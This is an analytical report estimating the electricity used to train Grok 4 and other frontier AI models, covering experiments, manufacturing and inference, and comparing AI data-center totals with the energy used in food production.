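The 246 million H100-hours is the only input specific to Grok 4, and xAI has never published it. Epoch AI estimated it from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training since. It warns that these figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". At Grok 4's launch, for instance, xAI indicated that pre-training had taken the same amount of computation as Grok 3's, but outsiders have to guess how much post-training added.

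### Starting from the computation instead

Sometimes nobody outside the company knows the chip-hours, but there is a usable estimate of the total computation. In that case the chip-hours can be worked out first:

> chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It can be much lower than the average share of peak power the chip draws, because a chip waiting for data from its memory does little arithmetic but still draws a lot of power. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent, and EPRI puts it at 30 to 40 percent, although the same chips draw 70 percent or more of their rated power.

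The total FLOP can often be counted. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Many newer models activate only some of their weights for each token, so only the active weights count in their totals.

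Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a closed model's training computation by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose computation is known. When Epoch AI checked this method on several models by hiding their true figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do when answering.

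Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The energy then depends on the utilization, which is the share of that maximum rate the chips achieve during training.

| Utilization | H100-hours | Energy at 1.28 kWh each |
|---|---|---|
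| 30% | 463 million | 592 GWh |
| 34% | 408 million | 522 GWh |
| 40% | 347 million | 444 GWh |
| 50% | 278 million | 355 GWh |
| 56% | 246 million | 315 GWh |

The two methods agree only if xAI's chips ran at 56 percent of their peak speed, which is above the usual range. The table includes 34 percent because Epoch AI's FLOP estimates imply that utilization for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, two large runs with disclosed chip-hours. If xAI's utilization was no higher, either Grok 4 used over 500 gigawatt-hours or its FLOP figure is too high.

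It isn't clear which. Part of the gap could come from number formats, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Post-training probably has the opposite effect, because the model writes out many attempts at a problem, and generating text usually makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic. The two starting figures also come from the same public statements, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that either was right. Still, the comparison suggests that 310 gigawatt-hours is more likely too low than too high.

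The same method gives an estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never described in detail. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and outsiders believe that OpenAI used A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At 34 percent utilization, the run would have taken 55 million chip-hours. With Epoch AI's standard overhead, a PUE of 1.1 and the 75 percent share, it would have used about 33 gigawatt-hours. The estimate falls to 22 gigawatt-hours at 50 percent utilization and rises to 37 at 30 percent.

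Training cost gives a rougher estimate of energy use. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so $30 million would buy 15 million chip-hours, which would use about 19 gigawatt-hours. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as the costs for developers who own their chips, so the same money might have covered twice as many chip-hours and nearly 40 gigawatt-hours. Anthropic may also have used different chips, so this method shows only that the run used tens of gigawatt-hours, not hundreds.

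### Checking Grok 4 against the site

A training run can't use more electricity than its data center can draw during the run. EPRI puts the peak power of Colossus at around 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s. At 75 percent of that, the site would take about 115 days to use 310 gigawatt-hours. xAI had doubled the site to 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts by May 2025, and at the same 75 percent of peak power the run would take about 57 days. EPRI says it is unclear how many chips were online when xAI trained Grok 4.

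Both durations are believable. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 about 140 days later, and the longest frontier runs had already lasted more than 100 days. A run of 1,000 gigawatt-hours would have needed 370 days on the smaller site or 185 on the larger one. The power supply therefore makes a total that high very unlikely, but it is consistent with both 250 and 450 gigawatt-hours.

Overhead factors of 2.03 and 1.2 imply that the chips use 1 ÷ (2.03 × 1.2), or 41 percent, of the site's power. As a check, Epoch AI also got 41 percent in a separate analysis of new AI data centers, using factors of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses at full load.

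The match is less impressive than it looks. That analysis covers a newer generation of Nvidia hardware, and it uses a smaller computing overhead and a larger building overhead than the Grok 4 estimate. These differences happen to cancel. Epoch AI also made both estimates.

Colossus itself is a better guide. Its 100,000 chips have a combined rating of 70 megawatts, which is 47 percent of the site's peak power of 150 megawatts. Dividing that peak by the number of chips gives 1,500 watts per chip, compared with 1,705 using Epoch AI's factors. Using 1,500 watts lowers the Grok 4 estimate from 315 to 277 gigawatt-hours.

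### How much each input matters

The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at Epoch AI's values, then sets all the inputs low or high together.

| Input | Epoch AI's value | Range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 200 to 460 million | 256 to 588 GWh |
| Rated power | 0.7 kW | fixed | 315 GWh |
| Overhead for other computing equipment | 2.03 | 1.82 to 2.14 | 282 to 332 GWh |
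| PUE | 1.2 | 1.08 to 1.3 | 283 to 341 GWh |
| Average share of peak power | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 273 to 344 GWh |
| All together | | | 179 to 735 GWh |

The low estimate of chip-hours is roughly what xAI seems to have used for Grok 3, and the high estimate comes from the FLOP method at 30 percent utilization. The low estimate of overhead includes only Nvidia's server, and the high estimate uses EPRI's 1,500 watts per chip. The PUE ranges from Google's level to the upper end for large cloud companies. The lowest average share is a little under BLOOM's 69 percent, to allow for more waiting in a much bigger cluster, and the highest is the peak the Brookhaven server reached under stress.

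The number of chip-hours affects the estimate far more than any other input. Varying it alone changes the total by a factor of 2.3. Varying the overhead, PUE and average share together, with chip-hours fixed, changes it by a factor of 1.8, from 220 to 393 gigawatt-hours. Better measurements of servers and cooling would improve the estimate a little, but it would improve much more if xAI disclosed the chip-hours.

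The extreme totals are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the likely range is about 235 to 600 gigawatt-hours. The power supply also makes the top of the range hard to believe. If Colossus had 150 megawatts of power until the end of April 2025 and 300 after that, and always ran at 75 percent load, the whole site would have used about 570 gigawatt-hours between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Some of that must have gone to experiments and other work. A higher total for Grok 4 is possible only if it includes pre-training that xAI did before Grok 3 came out.

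To be more cautious, one could apply the factor of three that Cottier and colleagues gave for chip-hours, which would widen the range to between 105 and 944 gigawatt-hours. That range seems too wide for Grok 4, because more is known about Colossus than about most training sites, but it would be reasonable for a model whose data center is unknown.

### Why published estimates disagree

Estimates of the same run often differ by a factor of two, even when they come from the same organization. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, estimated that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took around 35 megawatts of power, but Epoch AI now lists 18 megawatts.

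Both figures are peak power, so the average share of peak power can't explain the gap. PUE can't explain it either, because it is about 1.1 in both calculations. The gap must come from the number of chips or the power assumed per chip. In 2024 the researchers took the power of a TPU server from data published by Google, whereas Epoch AI now uses the 1.82 ratio from Nvidia's server. This change may not explain the whole gap.

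Estimates for Grok 3 also differ. Epoch AI's power list gives 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for its training, EPRI gives roughly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Epoch AI's list of very large models gives 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, an estimate it labels "high-precision". For power, Epoch AI's list gives 110 megawatts, while EPRI's paper gives 150 megawatts, which is the capacity of the whole site. The 110-megawatt figure would be consistent with about 80,000 H100s under Epoch AI's standard formula.

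Estimates for training Grok 4 differ most on emissions. Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tons of CO<sub>2</sub>, multiplying 315 gigawatt-hours by 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the rate for electricity from natural gas. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 72,816 tons. The report describes this as more than an average car emits in its lifetime, but it is about 1,150 times as much.

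The report doesn't include a derivation of its 72,816-ton figure, but dividing it by Epoch AI's 246 million H100-hours gives exactly 0.296 kilograms per hour. The report's figure for Grok 3, 59,200 tons, is exactly 200 million hours at the same rate. So Stanford almost certainly multiplied chip-hours by a fixed 0.296 kilograms.

Stanford's estimate works out to about 0.29 kilograms of emissions per H100-hour. A 700-watt chip alone would account for that if its electricity emitted 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the US average. With all the equipment included, an H100-hour takes 1.28 kilowatt-hours, so the electricity would have to emit only 0.23 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, far less than gas turbines emit. Stanford most likely left out most or all of the power that servers, switches and cooling use.

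That omission would account for a factor of 1.8 between the two estimates, and the dirtier electricity in Epoch AI's calculation would account for the remaining factor of 1.2. Epoch AI's figure is better for comparisons because it includes the whole data center and uses the fuel that xAI appears to have burned. The omission is also inconsistent with another part of the same chapter, where Stanford multiplies chip power by about 2.5 to get the capacity of the world's AI data centers.

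### How the power has grown

Epoch AI has used one method to estimate the peak power behind more than 200 models. These are some of the largest.

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.8 MW |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 MW |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 19 MW |
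| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 110 MW |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 43 MW |

The power used to train the frontier models in the list has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.2). Nearly all of that growth comes from using more chips, since power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year.

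Training computation has grown around fourfold a year, about twice as fast as power. Epoch AI attributes the difference to three changes over ten years. Hardware became 12 times as efficient, switching to shorter number formats gave another factor of 8, and training runs became 4 times as long.

Spreading the same training work over more days reduces the power a developer needs but not the energy. Because frontier runs have been getting longer, their energy has grown faster than their power. Epoch AI's and EPRI's figures imply that runs have been getting 15 to 26 percent longer each year, which would mean energy has grown by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 a year. Energy grew faster, close to threefold a year, between GPT-3 (1.3 gigawatt-hours) and Grok 4 (310 gigawatt-hours), but that rate comes from only two runs, and the Grok 4 figure is uncertain.

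Peak power is a poor measure of the energy a training run uses. Training PaLM took eight times as much computation as training GPT-3 but drew less than half the power, because Google used fewer, more efficient chips and ran them for longer.

No frontier model newer than Grok 4 appears to have a public estimate of its training energy. In Epoch AI's power list, the models released after Grok 3 all drew less power than it did, and Grok 4 isn't included. Epoch AI still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but that may only mean it is the most recent one outsiders could estimate. Stanford HAI notes that power figures are missing for many of the newest models because their developers disclose so little. In August 2025, EPRI thought it unlikely that any released model had needed substantially more power than Grok 3 or Grok 4, but developers have since had larger sites available.

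The size of those sites suggests how much energy a newer run could use. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. A run that occupied all of it for 100 days at 75 percent load would use nearly 2 terawatt-hours, about six times the estimate for Grok 4. No one outside Anthropic knows whether it has trained a model that way.

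## What to count besides the final training run

Epoch AI's estimate of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4 covers only the final run. It leaves out the earlier experiments, the making of the chips, and the electricity the model has used since its release. Including the experiments can bring the total to several times the energy of the final run. Manufacturing probably adds a few percent, and the electricity used after release depends on how many people use the model and for what.

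### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

Before a developer uses its largest computers for a months-long training run, it trains many smaller models to see which designs, data and settings work. Some runs fail and have to be restarted, and some finished models are never released.

Companies rarely say how much computing they use beyond the final training run, but a few have had to disclose what they spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on research and development computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. Total spending was therefore 10.4, 8.1 and 4.4 times the cost of the final runs, respectively.

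MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, reported one-year R&D computing costs of $141 million and $216 million in their filings. Denain and Wu matched each figure to the models the company released in a window starting one quarter later, because developers pay for computing months before they release a model. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours by assuming the chips reached 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

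These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the estimated share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, or about a factor of two either way. But even if the shares for all three companies were twice as high as estimated, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending.

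The OpenAI figure has an extra weakness. Epoch AI took the company's 2024 spending from documents shown to investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure, which brought the total to $5 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would have made up 12 percent of the total instead of 9.6 percent.

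These are also shares of spending, and a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Since an idle chip draws much less power, experiments should account for a smaller share of energy than of spending.

Ai2's measurements suggest that the multiplier is similar for chip-hours and energy. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, logged chip power at intervals of less than a second while the institute developed Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Everything except the final runs took 82.2 percent of the chip-hours and 80.9 percent of the chips' energy, so the multiplier is 5.6 for chip-hours and 5.2 for energy. Both are within the range that Denain and Wu got from company accounts, although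 Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model.

The shares above leave out the energy Ai2 used to generate artificial training data on the Frontier supercomputer. The paper reports 675 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> for this work, which corresponds to about 2.0 gigawatt-hours at the emissions rate it uses. That is slightly more than the 1.9 gigawatt-hours that all the final runs used. Including it brings the project's total to 12.3 gigawatt-hours, 6.3 times as much as the final runs used.

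The multiplier was much lower for Ai2's earlier models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, reported 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for the final runs, a multiplier of 1.5. (The same paper lists 230 megawatt-hours for OLMo 2 13B. The 157 that appears beside that model in some lists belongs to the smaller OLMo 2 7B.)

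The 2026 paper describes development's share of all computing as rising from about 50 percent to 82 percent. But in the 2025 paper, development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. The rise was therefore larger than the later paper suggests, though some of it may reflect better record-keeping, because the earlier work concentrated on pre-training.

The rest comes from the way developers now build models. After pre-training, Olmo 3 went through several more stages, each with its own settings to test. Development took 68.5 percent of the chip-hours in pre-training and more than 91 percent in every later stage, where researchers try many candidates and the final runs are short.

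| Developer | Share measured in | Final runs' share | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, earlier OLMo models | energy | 67% | 1.5 |
| MiniMax | spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | chip energy | 19.1% | 5.2 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 with artificial data | data center energy | 16% | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |

The size of the experiments matters as much as their number. Emma Strubell, a co-author of both Ai2 papers, led the 2019 estimate behind the "five cars" comparison. That estimate was far too high, mainly because it treated small trials as full-size training runs. Ai2's earlier models took 813 development runs, which averaged 0.56 megawatt-hours each, and 13 final runs, which averaged 70 megawatt-hours. Assuming that each development run used as much energy as a typical final run would overestimate the energy used in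 development by a factor of about 120.

### Training after the main run

Post-training used to be a small addition to the main training run. Since late 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, software checks which are right, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers use this method to make "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

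For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as the base model. The range is that wide mostly because little was known. Energy measurements are available for Olmo 3, for which Ai2 trained one 32-billion-weight base model and made two versions of it: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first. The base model took 1,515 megawatt-hours to train. The training specific to Think added 98 megawatt-hours, or 6.5 percent, and the training specific to Instruct added less than 6 megawatt-hours.

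Nearly all of Think's extra energy went into generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. According to Morrison and colleagues, generating them used 87 percent of the energy of Think's own post-training. The chips that updated the weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts, and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with 620 or more for chips in pre-training.

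Reinforcement learning's share of Olmo 3's total chip-hours rises to 17 percent if you include experiments, because Ai2 tried many versions of this training before settling on one.

The share of computing that the largest companies use for post-training is much less certain. If xAI repeated Grok 3's pre-training for Grok 4, the estimates of about 200 million H100-hours for Grok 3 and 246 million for Grok 4 would leave roughly a fifth of Grok 4's run for additional post-training, but this is a guess. Morrison and colleagues expect the share to keep growing, because models that use tools and carry out long tasks have to generate even more text per attempt. That seems right, but the developers of frontier models in 2026 have not published the share, so there is no good way to quantify the trend.

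Reinforcement learning also complicates energy estimates because it involves generating text, which uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. An energy estimate that starts from FLOP and applies a pre-training speed will therefore be too low for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

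Starting from chip-hours has the opposite problem, though a milder one. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight pre-training run used 1.36 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, close to the 1.28 that Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate implies. Think's reinforcement learning used 1.02, because so many chips were waiting. (Ai2 measured the chips' power but took the overhead for other equipment from Epoch AI, so the two figures are only partly independent.)

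Some totals already include post-training, so adding it again would count it twice. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run, and the 310 gigawatt-hour figure for Grok 4 also includes it.

### What this means for a run of 310 gigawatt-hours

Post-training is already included, so only the experiments need to be added. Applying the three companies' multipliers to 310 gigawatt-hours gives 1,400 to 3,200 gigawatt-hours, and the Olmo 3 multiplier of 5.2 gives 1,600.

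All of these multipliers look too high for Grok 4. At 75 percent of its 150-megawatt peak, Colossus would use about 990 gigawatt-hours in a full year, and the doubling of the site by May 2025 would have added nearly 200 more by the time Grok 4 came out. That makes at most 1,200 gigawatt-hours in the year before the release, less than four times the final run. That total also includes Grok 3's final run and answering users' questions. Unless xAI did much of its experimenting on other computers, a multiplier of two or three is more plausible, for a total of 600 to 900 gigawatt-hours.

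xAI probably differs from OpenAI because it put so much of its computing into one run. The company multipliers also describe everything a developer did in a year. A good part of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 must have gone to models that came out later or never, and the final runs in the same calculation included GPT-4o, the video generator Sora and several others. Charging all of the research to one model overstates what that model needed, and it makes the next one look almost free.

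A yearly total for the whole company avoids this problem. OpenAI's computers could draw about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have averaged about 0.36 gigawatts, and at 75 percent load the company would have used 2.4 terawatt-hours in 2024. R&D took 74 percent of OpenAI's computing budget that year. If energy use was split the same way, building models took roughly 1.8 terawatt-hours, nearly six times as much as Grok 4's final run.

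If 9.6 percent of that went to final runs, those runs together used about 170 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, the largest of them, are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges is about 185 million chip-hours, or 240 gigawatt-hours for that run alone. The two results differ by about 40 percent, which is reasonable agreement for figures this rough, and they suggest that OpenAI's R&D used around two terawatt-hours in 2024.

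### Making the chips, servers and buildings

Embodied energy is the energy used to make equipment and buildings, rather than to run them. For a training run, the usual method is to estimate the energy used to make a server, spread it over the server's working life, and count the share for the hours the run used. The energy used to make a server is hard to find, and most studies report emissions instead.

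Both Ai2 papers estimate the emissions from manufacturing and the water it uses. The life-cycle studies of Lucie 7B and Mistral's Large 2 also give manufacturing emissions, but none of the four studies reports how much energy the factories used.

Morrison and colleagues had no data from Nvidia on the emissions from making an H100, so in 2025 they used the BLOOM study's figure of 3,700 kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub> for a server with eight chips, or 463 kilograms per chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is 0.013 kilograms per chip-hour. They used the same rate for Olmo 3 and estimated that making the hardware accounted for 172 of the 4,251 tonnes emitted in total, about 4 percent.

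Chip manufacturing would add about 3,200 tonnes of emissions for Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours, or about 13 grams per chip-hour, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000 tonnes for the electricity. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where the grid emits roughly half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If the factories ran on a grid like that, the manufacturing emissions would correspond to about 6 gigawatt-hours, or 2 percent of the energy used in the run.

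This is a very rough number. It assumes that an H100 server takes no more energy to make than an older one, and that the chips work around the clock for four years. If a company replaces them after two, the run's share of the manufacturing energy doubles. The figure also leaves out the data center building, cooling plant and gas turbines, although these last much longer than chips, so only a small part of the energy used to make them should count toward any one run. But chip factories emit some greenhouse gases directly, so converting their emissions to energy overstates the energy they use. Even if the true figure is five times as high, manufacturing would add about 10 percent to the energy of Grok 4's final run, much less than the experiments add.

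Claims that manufacturing accounts for a large part of AI's footprint usually refer to its share of emissions, which depends heavily on the electricity the computers run on. If Ai2 had developed Olmo 3 on the French grid that BLOOM used, the electricity would have caused about 700 tonnes of emissions instead of 4,100, and manufacturing would have made up 20 percent of the total instead of 4. The energy use would have been the same on both grids, so the 20 percent figure is irrelevant to a comparison of energy.

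### Running the finished models

Whether a model uses more energy in training or in use depends on the number and kind of requests. Matching the energy of Grok 4's final training run would take 1.3 trillion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each, Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt. Long tasks with many steps use more energy per request. Our World in Data cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of around 50 watt-hours for a request to an AI agent that reasons as it works. About 6 billion such requests would use as much energy as the training run.

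The energy per request also depends on how busy the chips are. When Morrison and colleagues sent 2,400 prompts to OLMo 2 7B on a single H100, sending one per second took 20 times as much energy as sending them all at once, because a chip can answer many prompts together for little more than the energy of one. The model would have to answer about 1 billion prompts at the slow rate, or 21 billion at the fast one, to use as much energy as its training did.

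Epoch AI roughly splits the power used by AI as a whole into thirds for training, experiments and inference. This is hard to reconcile with the company accounts, in which experiments cost several times as much as final runs. Epoch AI may have counted runs for unreleased models as training, whereas Denain and Wu count them as research, which would explain part of the difference. Epoch AI published no details of how it reached the thirds, so the combined two-thirds for R&D is safer to use than the split between training and experiments.

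Newer figures show how a few companies divide their computing between R&D and inference.

| Company and period | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third |

The OpenAI figures for 2024, including $1.8 billion for inference, come from the same investor documents as before. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the true share for inference was higher. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, based on press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in six months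 and estimated that less than a third of this went to serving customers.

Inference has not taken a growing share at every company as the number of users has grown. Its share rose at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 and appears to have fallen at Anthropic since then, even though Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast. These are again shares of spending, and the companies may not separate training from inference in the same way. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate, because generating attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, yet developers count it as training.

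The two companies also aren't representative of all AI users. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest belongs to thousands of other users, including businesses that run models they didn't train, and nobody has measured how much of it goes to inference. Our World in Data's view that inference dominates AI's energy use may therefore be right for the world as a whole but wrong for Anthropic.

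### The totals for AI and for all data centers

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 percent of global generation, according to IEA figures reported by Our World in Data. AI-focused data centers used 155 terawatt-hours of that, and the other 330 went to centers that mostly do ordinary work such as email, video streaming and online banking. The split is approximate because some AI also runs in ordinary data centers.

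S&P Global's estimate of the total, which the Energy Institute uses, is 788 terawatt-hours, about 60 percent higher than the IEA's. Unlike the IEA's, it includes cryptocurrency mining, which uses perhaps 150 to 200 terawatt-hours, or half to two-thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from method, because S&P starts from the capacity of the world's data centers and has to assume how much of it they use.

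The IEA figure is better for comparison with AI, mainly because it leaves out cryptocurrency. It also has a reasonable record. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that a review of 258 older estimates found only two reliable sources, and that the IEA's method extends the work of one of them, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The IEA's estimate of 183 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2024 is within EPRI's range of 177 to 192, although the IEA works from equipment sales and EPRI from lists of data center projects.

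Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing worldwide was using tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand of roughly 30 gigawatts. A constant 30 gigawatts would add up to about 260 terawatt-hours in a year, or about 200 if the load averaged 75 percent of that. Both figures are rough projections, but they are well above the 155 terawatt-hours for 2025, as one would expect if AI's power needs have been doubling every year. No agency has yet published a total for 2026.

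### Choosing a boundary

The energy used in the final run alone is the right figure for comparing two models, or for working out how large a power supply a developer needs for its next run, because developers and researchers report it most consistently. An estimate of the energy it took to create Grok 4 should also include the experiments, which make the total two or three times as large and much less certain.

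| Question | What to count | Approximate figure |
|---|---|---|
| How do two training runs compare? | final run, including post-training | 310 GWh for Grok 4 |
| What did it take to create the model? | final run, experiments, failed runs, artificial data | 600 to 900 GWh for Grok 4 |
| How much energy does a developer use to build models? | all its R&D in a year | about 2 TWh for OpenAI in 2024 |
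| How much energy does one chatbot message use? | inference, plus a share of development | 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message |
| How does AI compare with another industry? | all AI data centers in a year | 155 TWh in 2025 |

Counting experiments multiplies the energy figure for one model, but it doesn't change the 155 terawatt-hour total, which already includes every company's experiments. Multiplying that total by five, or adding an estimate for training to it, would count the same electricity more than once.

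The yearly total leaves out only manufacturing, because official statistics count the energy used to make chips under industry. Whether to add that energy depends on what the figures for the other industry include. Figures for farming often include the energy used to make fertilizer, which farmers use up every season, but not the energy used to make tractors. Chips are more like tractors than fertilizer, so a comparison with such figures should leave out the energy used to make chips too.

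## How much energy food production uses

Growing, processing, selling and cooking the world's food takes roughly 20,000 to 26,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year. Farms use about 1,700 terawatt-hours of that, and the rest goes to fertilizer plants, food factories, trucks, shops and kitchens. In Africa and much of Asia, kitchens use more energy than all the other stages together.

These totals are much less certain than the 155 terawatt-hours for AI data centers. UN agencies usually say that food takes about 30 percent of the world's energy, a figure from a 2011 paper with patchy data. A 2020 study that used a single method for the whole world found 13 percent. The two totals are closer than those percentages suggest, because the percentages are shares of different measures of world energy use.

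### What each stage uses

Food production uses energy to make fertilizer and farm machinery. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer from ammonia, which they produce by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at about 200 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 500°C. Most get the hydrogen from natural gas, which they also burn as fuel. Sims (2011), in *Energy-Smart Food for People and Climate*, estimated that making all types of fertilizer took about 7 exajoules (1,900 terawatt-hours) in 2000. Nitrogen fertilizer alone takes around 5 exajoules a year, about 5 percent of the world's natural gas. Manufacturing and maintaining tractors and other farm machines takes another 1.5 exajoules.

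Diesel is the main fuel on farms. The world's 27 million tractors burned about 5 exajoules in 2005, most of the roughly 6 exajoules that farms use directly. Irrigation pumps use only about 0.2 exajoules, although irrigated land grows around 40 percent of the world's cereals. Farmers also use energy to dry grain, heat greenhouses and house animals. Fishing boats and fish farms use about 2 exajoules more, which Sims counts separately.

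Farms in rich countries use about 152 megajoules of fossil fuel for every hour of human work, and farms in poorer countries about 4. Farms that use more fuel per hour of work don't always use more energy per tonne of food. American maize growers used three times as much energy per hectare in 2007 as in 1945 but harvested four times as much grain.

Meat takes more energy than grain because farmers have to grow the feed first. A feedlot needs about 32 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of edible beef, and that kilogram has taken 80 to 100 megajoules (22 to 28 kilowatt-hours) by the time it leaves the farm. Chicken takes 25 to 35 megajoules. Vegetables grown in a heated greenhouse can take more than chicken, at around 40 megajoules per kilogram.

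Food factories mainly need heat, much of it from natural gas, and electricity for refrigeration and motors. *Estimating energy consumption and GHG emissions in the U.S. food supply chain* (Armstrong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes 37 percent of the energy used in American food and drink factories to heating, 15 percent to motors and 10 percent to cooling. Some studies also count the energy used to make plastic, aluminum, glass and cardboard for packaging.

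Transport runs almost entirely on oil and usually accounts for a small share of food's energy use. Apples shipped from New Zealand to Europe are an extreme case. Sims cites a survey that found they take 7.7 megajoules per kilogram: 1.5 in the orchard, 0.5 after harvest, 1.5 for packaging and 4.2 for shipping. Most food travels a much shorter distance. The customer's drive to the shop can add another 1 to 4 megajoules per kilogram. If the shopper buys very little, the drive can use about as much energy per kilogram as shipping the apples.

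Nearly all the energy shops use is electricity, mostly for refrigeration and lighting. Home kitchens in rich countries use electricity and gas, and the refrigerator often uses more than the cooker. About 35 percent of the world's people still cooked with wood in 2019, according to a joint report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and the FAO (2021). An open fire is only 10 to 15 percent efficient. Sims estimates that cooking uses 5 to 7 megajoules per kilogram of food on average, but 10 to 40 for rice over an open fire and more than 200 for beans, which take much longer.

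The table compares Sims's split for the world with the American one for 2016. The world figures combine some stages.

| Stage | Main energy sources | World | US, energy as delivered | US, primary energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer, feed and farm work | gas, diesel | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Processing and packaging | gas, electricity | 42%, with transport | 23% | 21% |
| Transport | diesel | with processing | 4% | 2% |
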